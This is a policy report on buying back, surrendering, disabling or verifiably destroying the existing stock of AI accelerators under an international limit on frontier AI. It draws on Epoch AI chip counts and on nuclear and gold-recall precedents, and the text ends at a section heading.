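# Buying back, surrendering and verifiably destroying existing AI accelerators

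## The existing stock of AI chips and the case for retiring it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Several proposals for an international limit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) would work by controlling these chips, because developers need them and only a few firms can make them. Such a limit has to cover both chips not yet made and the roughly 20 million that chip designers had shipped by the end of 2025. Retiring these existing chips means taking them out of unrestricted use. A government might buy them, order their owners to hand them over, destroy them, switch them off, or move them to sites where inspectors can monitor them.

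Nobody has yet run such a program, so anyone judging the idea has to rely on written proposals, technical facts about chips, and analogies with older programs for uranium, missiles, gold and guns.

### What the chips do and how analysts count them

Training a model consists of adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, by an enormous quantity of simple arithmetic. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the FLOP it performs per second, so the two connect directly:

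total FLOP = number of chips × rated speed × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) to train. If a developer achieves half the H100's rated speed, one chip would need about 127 years to do that training. Around 500 chips could do it in ninety days, and a training run a hundred times larger would take some 50,000 chips the same time. Large models also need many chips for their memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, and an H100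 holds 80, so the model has to be spread across many chips that work as one machine over very fast links.

Frontier projects therefore use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, each costing as much as a new car, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks computing hardware, and most public figures on the stock come from it.) The leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Better chips account for less of the growth than one might think. In an Epoch analysis that IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites, about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer runs and only 27% from faster hardware. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power.)

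Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses rated speeds and leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, and rougher for other work, so it suits a treaty about training.

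### How many there are and who owns them

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to a named owning company and attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown holders. The study calls these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, because China's 5.5% share matches the "just over 5%" of world computing power that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives for Chinese companies. The total is similar in either unit, since Epoch puts both the number of chips and the number of H100-equivalents at about 20 million.

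Combining that split with Epoch's ownership shares gives a rough picture of the stock at the end of 2025. "Hyperscalers" are the companies that run the largest data centers.

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 9.3 | 46% |
| Other named companies, such as xAI | 1.4 | 7% |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 | 5.5% |
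| Smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.4 | 17% |

The five US hyperscalers increased their share of the total from 63% in early 2024 to 71% by the end of 2025, Epoch AI found. This concentration would make a buyback easier, since five sellers hold most of the stock. One complication is that OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies best known for frontier AI, own little of it and rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind's at 1.6 million and Anthropic's at 1.2 million, with wide error bars. Outside investors also co-own some clusters, and other clusters serve as collateral for loans, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A government that wanted clear title to a data center's chips might therefore have to settle with a lender and a joint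 venture as well as the nominal owner.

Epoch AI's total covers dedicated accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, everything Nvidia sold before 2022, and unsold inventory. It doesn't subtract chips that have since worn out, and it includes chips that have been delivered but not yet installed. Epoch estimated that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. For most of its estimates for individual chips and quarters, the upper end of the 90% interval is about twice the lower end.

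As of November 2026, Epoch AI's latest world total was for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock has grown at the same pace, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. There is firmer data for part of that growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

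The split between the United States and China depends on what one counts. Epoch estimated in October 2026, from customs records and Chinese domestic production, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China's share is higher by number of chips, about 18%, because more of its chips are slow. That figure comes second-hand from a Taiwanese press report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which also puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. The 5% figure for Chinese ownership excludes chips smuggled in despite US export controls. Epoch's median estimate for those is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the 1.12 million brings China to about 9% of the end-2025 stock, close to the customs-based estimate.

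Smuggled chips matter more to a retirement program than their share of the stock suggests, because their holders have already evaded controls and have strong reasons not to declare what they have. Epoch AI estimated the quantity of smuggled chips indirectly, using allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and, separately, data on the resale market inside China. The two estimates overlap substantially but do not agree. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, judges that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely from abroad together probably make up almost half of the compute that China uses.

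### Why tracking new chips is not enough

AI chips are easy to control at the point of production because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the leading chips, three firms make most of the specialized memory, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that in the worst case governments could halt production. Why, then, would governments also need to retire existing chips?

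The argument starts from the fact that a training run needs a certain amount of computation, regardless of the world's total. MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier, a thousand H100s reach that limit in twelve days, whether the rest of the world has one million monitored chips or a hundred million.

The existing stock is very large compared with that number. By Epoch's median estimate, one percent of the chips smuggled into China would be 6,600 H100-equivalents. In one building with good networking, they would perform more than 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days.

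These chips will not become harmless soon, either. Epoch found that a leading chip design drops out of frontier training about four years after its release. This happens because newer chips are cheaper to run, so an owner who cannot get newer chips will keep using the old ones. Better algorithms also keep increasing what a developer can do with a fixed amount of computation. Scher and colleagues expect future models trained at their compute ceiling to be more capable, perhaps much more capable, than models trained at that scale today.

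A register of new chips does not cover chips sold before it opened. If enough of these older chips are kept together outside monitoring, their owner can break the agreement without acquiring any new ones.

The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the scale of training at which models become dangerous. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows that scale, so they chose a low ceiling, which several public models already exceed. If the dangerous scale were 10²⁷ FLOP, the same 6,600 chips would need almost five years to reach it. A violator who wanted to finish in four months would need about 100,000 chips, and the building to house them would be very conspicuous. Leftover stocks of a few thousand chips would then hardly matter. As the danger threshold falls, the case for retiring every old chip gets stronger, but finding them also gets harder.

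Koopmanschap and Barten focus on that difficulty. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The MIRI draft would require monitoring for any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about 600 times smaller. Paper trails help, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and knowing the owner does not necessarily reveal the address. Epoch's catalog of large sites, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covered 15% of the stock when Koopmanschap and Barten used it. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44%, at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Governments that can inspect sites and compel declarations could do much better than a small research group using public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that, as the threshold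 is lowered, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

An agreement must therefore bring the old chips under control, but keeping them in a monitored data center may be enough, without anyone buying or destroying them. The case for retirement in the strict sense, where the chips stop working for good, depends on the further claim that monitoring will fail, either because a government might one day expel the inspectors or because rivals will never fully believe the reports.

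### The objection from new production

A sceptic can object to spending billions on collecting old chips that a few quarters of production will replace. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 will make up 40% of the total at the end of 2026, 16% a year later and about 6% at the end of 2028. Epoch gives this kind of growth as a reason not to worry much about older sales data, since the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

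The objection holds against a buyback on its own. A government that bought a million H100-equivalents in the autumn of 2026 while the factories kept running would have removed about half as much computing power as Broadcom shipped in one quarter. The money it spent might also help pay for the replacements.

The argument that new production will outgrow the old stock mostly fails against a combined program like MIRI's draft, which would track new chips while locating existing ones and set a fixed limit on what may remain outside monitored sites. Because all new chips would be tracked, the only untracked chips available for a violation would be old ones, however much production grew. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the tracking of new chips works, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins.

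The "existing stock" in any agreement will be whatever chips exist on the day it takes effect, and most of those may not have been made yet. At present growth rates, each year of delay makes the stock to be retired about two and a half times larger.

Another option is to wait for the old chips to wear out. AI hardware generally lasts several years, though Epoch notes that the exact figure is disputed. If new chips could not leak into the untracked stock, it would shrink on its own, which might be good enough for a slow-moving danger. But the untracked stock would be largest in the first years, when the parties would trust each other least.

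### Five different things to do with a chip

Writers on this subject use "buyback", "surrender" and "dismantling" loosely, and the differences affect both the cost and the result.

A purchase transfers ownership at a price the holder accepts, but it doesn't disable the chip. If a government bought 100,000 H100s and installed them in a national laboratory, they would all still be in use. Compulsory surrender removes the holder's right to refuse. It may or may not come with compensation, and the amount is a legal and political question separate from the duty to hand over the chips. A buyback program usually pays people to turn something in. Some buybacks are voluntary offers, while others compensate people for giving up what a ban prohibits.

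Destruction makes a chip permanently unusable. An international agreement would need verified destruction, meaning that the other parties can confirm it, because a state that destroys its chips in private does not reassure its rivals. Disablement leaves the chip intact but stops it from computing, either by cutting its power or by locking its firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. Because disablement can be reversed, it appeals to owners who hope to get their chips back and worries everyone else. MIRI's draft uses it as a fallback when inspectors cannot determine what chips are doing. The operator must then power the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off, which would be unnecessary if the chips were destroyed.

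Consolidation moves chips to declared, monitored facilities, or keeps them there, and allows their continued use. The owner may stay the same. Of the five options, it gives up the least economic value but leaves the most chips available for a breakout, a rush by one party to build forbidden AI before the others can stop it.

In practice, a program would have to combine these measures, because buying or seizing chips determines who controls them but not what happens to them afterward. Destroying, disabling or consolidating chips each requires some way to get the owner to cooperate.

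### Who has proposed what

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, has made the most sweeping proposal, which is to dismantle the whole supply chain for AI computing, both the advanced chips and the factories that produce them. Governments would buy out the companies involved and pay people to hand in unaccounted-for chips, possibly at well above the market price. Countries, starting with the United States and China, would make an international commitment to the plan and check each other's compliance. Some surveillance of former industry workers might be needed to stop them from rebuilding the industry in secret.

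Krueger expects that as chips spread and dangerous AI gets cheaper to build, governments will either drift into mass surveillance or, after some disaster, start bombing data centers. Part of Krueger's case for removing the hardware early is that it would spare them that choice. Krueger thinks this would set AI hardware back about a decade, a modest loss that ordinary users of phones and laptops would hardly notice. That seems to understate the loss, given how many people and businesses now use AI every day. Krueger is also reassured that most chips are in data centers, which are hard to hide. That is true of large sites, but much less so of the small ones that Koopmanschap and Barten worry about. The proposal is still an outline, with no prices, no source of funding, and no line between the chips that must go and the ones people may keep.

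Other proposals would keep the chips working. MIRI's draft would mainly consolidate them in monitored facilities, and Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would track them and leave them in use. Proposals to retire chips are rare in this literature. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the enforcement policies of eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories, from satellite surveillance to whistleblower protections. Four of the eight include kill switches, which would disable chips remotely, and only MIRI's draft includes consolidation. None of the categories is for buying or destroying chips.

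No government has adopted Krueger's, MIRI's or the AI Futures Project's plan. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for an agreement like theirs does not yet exist.

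## One state paying to reduce another's stock: Megatons to Megawatts and Nunn–Lugar

The nearest precedent for one government paying another to give up AI chips is the United States paying Russia and other former Soviet states to give up nuclear material and weapons after the Cold War. In the largest purchase, nicknamed Megatons to Megawatts, Russia turned 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel and sold it to an American company between 1995 and 2013. The uranium was enough for about 20,000 warheads, according to *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. The Nunn–Lugar program, which ran alongside it, paid for dismantling weapons.

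### How the uranium deal began

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors use uranium enriched to 4–5%, and Soviet weapons uranium was enriched to about 90%. Enriching uranium to that level takes large plants, but diluting it for reactors is mostly a matter of mixing it with less enriched uranium. In the autumn of 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Thomas Neff, who studied nuclear fuel markets at MIT, calculated that the uranium in one warhead would sell for more than half a million dollars as reactor fuel.

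*The End of the HEU Deal* (Combs, 2013) recounts what happened next, based on an interview with Neff. On October 19, Neff approached Viktor Mikhailov, the head of the Soviet weapons program, in the hallway outside a Washington meeting. Mikhailov asked how much he could sell. Neff, who knew little about Soviet production, suggested 500 tonnes and was surprised when Mikhailov said he could do that. The New York Times printed Neff's proposal five days later. American agencies could not agree on a response, so Neff persuaded Mikhailov to make the offer himself. The two governments signed an agreement in February 1993.

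Mikhailov needed the money. Jeffrey Hughes, an adviser at the US Energy Department, recalls in MIT Technology Review's *A Farewell to Arms* that the proceeds "basically were the budget" of Russia's atomic ministry. Neff also thought a sale would work better than a treaty obligation. In *Liquidating the Cold War*, he argues that once a warhead had a price, the factories and closed cities that built it would guard it closely and ask for more to destroy, because their wages depended on it.

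### Turning weapons uranium into fuel

Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, the fullest account of the deal, comes from a State Department adviser and gives the recipe for a typical year. Russian plants cut the metal from weapons into chips, burned it to an oxide, purified it and converted it to a gas. They then mixed 30 tonnes of it, at 90% uranium-235, with 885 tonnes of weaker uranium at 1.5%:

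(30 × 90% + 885 × 1.5%) ÷ 915 ≈ 4.4%

The resulting 915 tonnes were ordinary reactor fuel material. To meet the industry's specifications, Russia had to dilute the weapons material with something cleaner than natural uranium, which it made by re-enriching the waste from earlier enrichment. The weapons material contained too much of two unwanted isotopes, uranium-234 and uranium-236, to be diluted with natural uranium.

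That step makes the economics less attractive than they first look. A year's fuel was worth about $700 million, or some $23,000 per kilogram of weapons uranium, close to Neff's figure of $24,000, twice the value of gold. The fuel contained about 5.5 million separative work units (SWU), the industry's measure of enrichment, but making the diluting material had used up about 4 million. Only about a quarter of the enrichment Russia sold was therefore a net gain from the weapons. Timbie calls dilution an inefficient way to make fuel and says it makes economic sense only as a way to get rid of weapons material. Russia still profited, partly because American trade rules shut out most of its other uranium.

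Dilution was reversible, because an enrichment plant could have raised the fuel back to weapons grade. Russia had the right to check that American plants were not doing so. The change became permanent only after American reactors had burned the fuel.

### The disputes over price and trade

The United States appointed the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) to carry out the sale, and Russia appointed Tenex, its atomic ministry's export company. The American government owned USEC until 1998, then sold it to investors. The two companies set an opening price of $82.10 per SWU. The 500 tonnes contained 92 million SWU, so Russia could expect about $7.5 billion for the enrichment. The natural uranium in the fuel was worth about another $4 billion.

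Trade law delayed that second payment for years. In November 1991, before anyone had negotiated a deal, American uranium producers and a union of enrichment workers complained that the Soviet Union was selling uranium below fair value. The Commerce Department then required a deposit of 116% on such imports, which stopped them. A settlement in October 1992 allowed unlimited imports of enrichment from dismantled weapons but barred new sales of natural uranium while the market price was under $13 a pound, and the price stayed well below that.

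American utilities normally bought natural uranium from a mine and sent it to USEC for enrichment. Under the deal, USEC gave them Russian fuel instead, and the natural uranium they had sent piled up unused. The contract required USEC to pay Russia for that uranium only when USEC used or sold it, or when the deal ended in 2013, so Russia was paid promptly for only two-thirds of what it delivered.

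A 1996 law gave Russia title to the leftover uranium and a slowly rising quota for selling it in the United States. In June 1998 three Western companies agreed to buy most of it. They backed out within a month because bidders for USEC had discovered that the company planned to sell a large stock of government uranium, which would push prices down. Russia stopped shipping, and that September Boris Yeltsin told Bill Clinton that he was about to announce that the deal had failed. Congress then paid $325 million for the uranium from two years of deliveries. In March 1999 the companies signed a new contract that let them decline uranium they did not want, and the United States agreed to return the rest to Russia.

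The enrichment price caused a separate dispute because it rose with American inflation, to about $90 by 2001, while market prices fell. In 1999 USEC, by then a private company, considered resigning unless the government paid it $200 million. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the responsible committee had no procedure for replacing USEC, although a presidential order required one. Officials interviewed other candidates, and USEC dropped the demand. From 2003 a formula set the price at a discount to the three-year average of published market prices, with a review to make sure that Russia received at least $7.5 billion for the enrichment by 2013.

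Third-party claims also complicated the uranium purchase. Ukraine wanted compensation for the material in 1,900 strategic warheads it was sending to Russia, so the United States advanced Russia $160 million to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel. In May 2000 Russia halted shipments because a Swiss trading company that had won a judgment against it was trying to seize the payments. An executive order then protected the payments from seizure. A chip purchase would face similar problems wherever lenders hold the chips as collateral.

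Published totals differ widely. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) describes an $8 billion program, Tenex estimated $13 billion in revenue for Russia's federal budget, and US energy secretary Ernest Moniz puts Russia's revenue at $17 billion in The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of US-Russian Nuclear Deal* (2013). The lowest figure probably covers only USEC's purchases of enrichment, and the highest probably includes the natural uranium, which became much more valuable during the deal. Utilities covered most of the total through their fuel purchases. American taxpayers paid for some of the natural uranium, the monitoring, and the upkeep of an Ohio enrichment plant that USEC closed as Russian fuel replaced its output.

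### What each side could inspect

The United States needed to know that Russia was diluting weapons uranium and not selling newly made fuel at a guaranteed price. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) reports that US monitors could visit the Russian plants up to six times a year, for at most five days at a time, after thirty working days' notice. At one plant in the Urals they had a permanent office and daily access. They put American seals on containers, copied accounting records, and watched Russian technicians measure the uranium with American instruments. Later they installed devices on the mixing pipes to record the gas's enrichment and flow rate continuously. Russia had matching rights at the American plants.

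About a third of the fuel delivered through 1998 had left Russia before monitoring began at the plant it came from. American officials had accepted this to get the uranium out of Russia quickly. In October 1996 Russia agreed to stronger measures in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries, but the first pipe monitors still arrived two years late.

Monitors never saw a warhead being dismantled, because the designs were secret. They could confirm that weapons-grade uranium entered the blending pipes, but not that it had come from a weapon. The famous figure of 20,000 warheads was converted from tonnes of uranium, not counted. This hardly mattered, since the aim was to get rid of the uranium whatever its history. A chip program would have similar trouble establishing origins, but it would matter whether the chips were old or had just left the factory.

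### Nunn–Lugar: paying for dismantlement

Unlike the uranium deal, which bought a product, the Nunn–Lugar program paid for a service. It was named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who got it through Congress in 1991. Russia had already agreed to large cuts in its arsenal but could hardly afford to carry them out. The United States helped mostly by supplying equipment and contractors' work: tools for cutting up missiles and submarines, demolition of silos, rail transport for warheads and better security at storage sites. The *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran the program, gives the counts up to May 2013.

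| Item | Stock around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

The agency also counted 616 train shipments of warheads and 24 storage sites with security upgrades. Nunn–Lugar was not solely responsible for these results, because Russia would have retired many aging weapons anyway. But the program seems to have made the work faster and safer, and to have been responsible for much of the disarmament of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which gave up all the Soviet weapons they had inherited.

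The cost was small by military standards. The Pentagon's part cost roughly $8–10 billion over two decades. For fiscal year 2013, the Obama administration requested $519 million for the Pentagon's part, or about $880 million including related work by other departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

Some of the money was wasted, and the best-known case is a direct warning for a chip program. The United States spent around $100 million on a plant in Siberia to dispose of the liquid fuel from scrapped missiles. In 2002, with the plant ready, Russian officials disclosed that Russia had already used the fuel to launch commercial satellites. The Pentagon's inspector general criticized managers for relying on Russian assurances without a binding commitment to deliver the fuel. The United States spent about as much planning a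 second plant, for burning solid rocket motors, before local opposition helped end the project. It also paid for a large store at Mayak, in the Urals, for plutonium from dismantled weapons. As late as 1999, GAO found, Russia had not accepted measures to confirm that the plutonium stored there would come from weapons. In each case the United States committed large sums before securing the access or deliveries that would make the spending worthwhile.

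By 2012 Russia was richer and less willing to let American officials into its military sites. It announced that it would not renew the agreement, which expired in June 2013. A narrower arrangement kept some nuclear security work going until Russia ended most of it at the close of 2014. Once Russia no longer wanted the help, the United States lost its access and the knowledge that came with it, although the submarines and silos stayed destroyed.

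### Project Sapphire, an outright purchase

Kazakhstan's case was simpler. After independence, it had about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in a poorly protected warehouse at a metals plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. The government had no use for it and worried about theft, and American officials worried that Iran might try to buy it. In the autumn of 1994, under Project Sapphire, an American team of about thirty people spent several weeks packing the uranium into containers. Air Force cargo planes then flew it to the United States, where it went to the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee.

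Kazakhstan received cash and aid worth, by most accounts, roughly $25 million. At Neff's price the uranium was worth about $14 million as fuel, so the United States probably paid well above market value to put it out of reach. The United States also took the whole stock in a single operation and did not need inspectors in Kazakhstan for the next twenty years. This worked because the stock was small and all in one place, and its owner was glad to be rid of it.

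### The plutonium agreement that failed

Disposing of weapons plutonium is expensive because it yields nothing worth selling. In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of it, and both later planned to turn it into reactor fuel. But plutonium fuel costs more to make than it is worth. The American fuel plant ran so far over budget that in 2016 the Obama administration proposed to stop building it and instead mix the plutonium with inert material and bury it. By 2018 the Energy Department estimated that burial would cost $20 billion and finishing the fuel program $49 billion.

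Burial was cheaper, but the agreement required Russia's consent to a change of method, and the United States decided not to wait for it. Burial was also easier to undo, because a chemical plant can separate plutonium from the inert filler. Separating weapons uranium from the uranium used to dilute it takes an enrichment plant, since the two are chemically the same. Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016. The blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) argues that Russia cared little about the plutonium itself but had good reason to resent the United States disregarding a binding obligation.

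Russia formally withdrew in October 2025, although the agreement had never entered into force because Russia never published its 2011 ratification law, according to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025). A 2016 Russian decree barring military use of the 34 tonnes appears to remain valid. The United States has also changed course again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to most of the burial program, and by June 2026 the Energy Department was negotiating with five companies over using 19.7 tonnes of plutonium for advanced reactor fuel and research, according to IPFM's *US Department of Energy in negotiations with five companies over surplus plutonium* (2026).

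Both countries made the same promise, neither stood to make money from it, and 25 years later most of the plutonium still exists.

### Do the same conditions hold for chips?

The uranium deal depended on unusual circumstances. Russia was desperate for cash and had more weapons uranium than it needed. The conversion was hard to reverse but left a valuable product that Russia could sell and American utilities could use. Neff himself later called the deal a product of its time. Applying these conditions to chips is reasoning by analogy.

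The analogy is weakest on the seller's need for money. xAI's Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip in hardware, and at that rate the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies would cost about $39 billion. The United States could pay that, although it is more than twice what Russia earned from its uranium in two decades. But while Russia's atomic ministry could barely pay its staff, China's government could find $39 billion without selling anything, and it regards AI as a strategic industry, so it has no reason to accept.

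No one regards AI chips as surplus, either. Mikhailov could offer 500 tonnes of uranium because Russia had, by one American estimate, about 1,270 tonnes at the end of 1994. It kept more than half its stock and remained a nuclear superpower. The companies that own AI chips are buying more as fast as they can. They might call their oldest chips surplus, but those are the chips that matter least to an agreement. A partial sale would also achieve less with chips than with uranium. Removing 40% of Russia's uranium was a real gain because nobody could steal what had been removed. If a training run becomes dangerous at the low ceiling in MIRI's draft, a country that gave up 40% of its chips could still carry out thousands of such runs.

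Buying working AI chips could also make the buyer more threatening, because it would gain the same computing power it had feared in the seller's hands. If the United States bought China's chips and ran them, China would have more to fear than before. Diluted uranium does not pose this problem, because a utility can use it to generate electricity but not to make a bomb.

A chip deal would also have to move faster than the uranium deal. Uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, so Russia could deliver it in yearly lots over two decades, and each side could punish the other by withholding the next shipment or payment. Chips stay useful for frontier training for only about four years, so if the seller delivered slowly, the last chips would be obsolete when they arrived. The buyer would have to collect nearly all of them at the start and would lose the leverage that kept Russia and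 USEC negotiating.

### What could correspond to dilution

Dilution worked because a bomb needs concentrated uranium and a reactor doesn't. AI chips are loosely similar, since a large training run needs many chips in one place with fast links between them. But governments probably couldn't make chips safe by spreading them out, because they would be so easy to bring back together. Reassembling a cluster takes trucks, cables and a building with enough power, whereas re-enriching diluted uranium takes an industrial plant. Scattered chips would also be harder for inspectors to watch.

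A better candidate is to permanently disable the chip's fast links to other chips and leave the rest working. An H100 altered this way could still run any model that fits in its own memory, so it could serve chatbots, translate documents or analyze images, but it would be a poor component for a frontier training run. This keeps some of the value, as dilution did, but the loss would be heavy. The largest models have to be spread across many chips, which must exchange data quickly to answer users at a reasonable speed. The owner would therefore lose the best-paid work, which is serving those models, as well as the dangerous training runs.

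The conversion also might not hold. Developers can train over slower connections, though less efficiently, and they are getting better at it. Much of the computing in recent training methods goes to running a model many times and learning from its attempts, which depends less on fast links than older methods did. How reversible the change is would depend on how technicians made it. A firmware setting would resemble the plutonium mixture, since a skilled team with the right keys could reverse it. Physical damage inside the chip package would be closer to isotopic dilution, but nobody has shown that inspectors could confirm such damage on a million chips without breaking the rest of each chip.

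Salvage doesn't help much either, because a destroyed chip yields only a little metal, worth a tiny fraction of the purchase price. Whoever pays for verified destruction is paying only for the stock to shrink, as the United States was with plutonium, and programs of that kind need funding in every year's budget.

The deal with Ukraine suggests another way to preserve value. Ukraine gave up warheads and received fuel for its power stations, a harmless form of the same material. A country that surrendered chips could similarly receive a guaranteed amount of computing from a monitored data center, restricted to permitted uses. Its hospitals and companies would keep their AI services, while its government would lose the means to train a forbidden model in secret. However, the country would depend on whoever ran the data center. Even the United States, which had other suppliers, held stocks of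 uranium in case Russia stopped deliveries. China would probably insist on having the data center on its own soil, in which case its chips would be consolidated and monitored but not surrendered.

### Who would pay whom

In all of these nuclear programs, the richer party paid and the poorer party made most of the reductions. With chips, the richest party also has by far the largest stock. The five US hyperscalers own about 14.3 million H100-equivalents, some thirteen times what Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies. If the United States simply paid China to give up its chips, China would accept permanent inferiority for money it doesn't need.

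Cutting both stocks by the same percentage would leave China proportionally just as far behind. If each country could instead keep a million H100-equivalents, the American hyperscalers would have to retire more than 13 million and the known Chinese owners little more than 100,000. China's smuggled chips would raise its share of the cuts, but only if it admitted to having them. One might even expect China to pay the United States for giving up more chips, but it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that. Most of the compensation would instead go from each government to the chip owners in its own country.

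Cross-border payment makes more sense for third countries. A state with a few thousand chips, weak security and no ambition to build frontier AI might be happy to sell the chips, as Kazakhstan was to sell its uranium. A buyer could offer well above the market price and still spend little, then fly the chips out in one operation.

China would need an inducement other than cash. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any agreement to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. The threat has some substance because China still depends on foreign technology for its best chips. But pressure alone seems a poor way to get a country to hand over chips it already has, because a government that expects to lose its supply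 has a strong reason to keep its existing stock and hide some of it.

The uranium deal's trade rules are a more promising model. The United States had closed its market to most Russian uranium and then opened it to uranium from weapons, so Russia could earn access only by disarming. Under a similar chip agreement, the United States could license the sale of one new chip to a monitored data center in China for every old chip that China surrendered. China would get better hardware and the world would have fewer untracked chips. But newer chips are several times faster, so a one-for-one trade would increase China's computing power. To prevent this, the licenses would need to count H100-equivalents instead of chips. The scheme would also depend on effective monitoring.

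China would also want matching American reductions, and it could cite the plutonium agreement as a reason to wait until they were complete before giving up much of its own stock. Under that agreement, the United States changed its disposal method when the original one became too expensive, without the consent it had promised to seek. Retiring millions of American chips would cost far more than the plutonium plant did, and several Congresses and probably more than one president would have to fund it.

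## Compulsory surrender of private property with compensation

Even if a government had the money to buy chips, some owners would refuse any price it offered. It could then order them to surrender their chips and pay them the compensation the law requires. The United States did this with its citizens' gold in 1933. It paid the holders who obeyed, and nine months later it raised the official price of gold by 69%.

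### The gold recall

In the winter of 1933, Americans who had lost faith in their banks were withdrawing gold coins and gold certificates, which were banknotes the Treasury promised to redeem in coin at $20.67 per ounce of gold. On March 6, two days after becoming president, Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country and barred withdrawals of gold for hoarding. On March 9, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which extended a 1917 wartime law to peacetime emergencies. The act let the president investigate, regulate or prohibit hoarding, and it let the Treasury secretary require people to deliver their gold in exchange for the same amount of ordinary currency.

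*Executive Order 6102* (Roosevelt, 1933), issued on April 5, required everyone in the continental United States to deliver their gold coin, bullion and certificates to a Federal Reserve bank or a member bank by May 1. People could keep up to $100 in coin and certificates (just under five ounces of gold), as well as rare coins and whatever gold they needed for their trade. Gold held in trust for foreign governments and central banks was also exempt. The banks paid face value, the Treasury covered transport, and holders could apply for more time in cases of extraordinary hardship. Anyone who willfully disobeyed faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both.

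The $100 allowance exempted most households. MIRI's draft would do the same for hobbyists by allowing them to keep up to 16 H100s. The H100 allowance is worth far more, about $500,000 in 2025 by Scher and colleagues' estimate.

### How much gold came back

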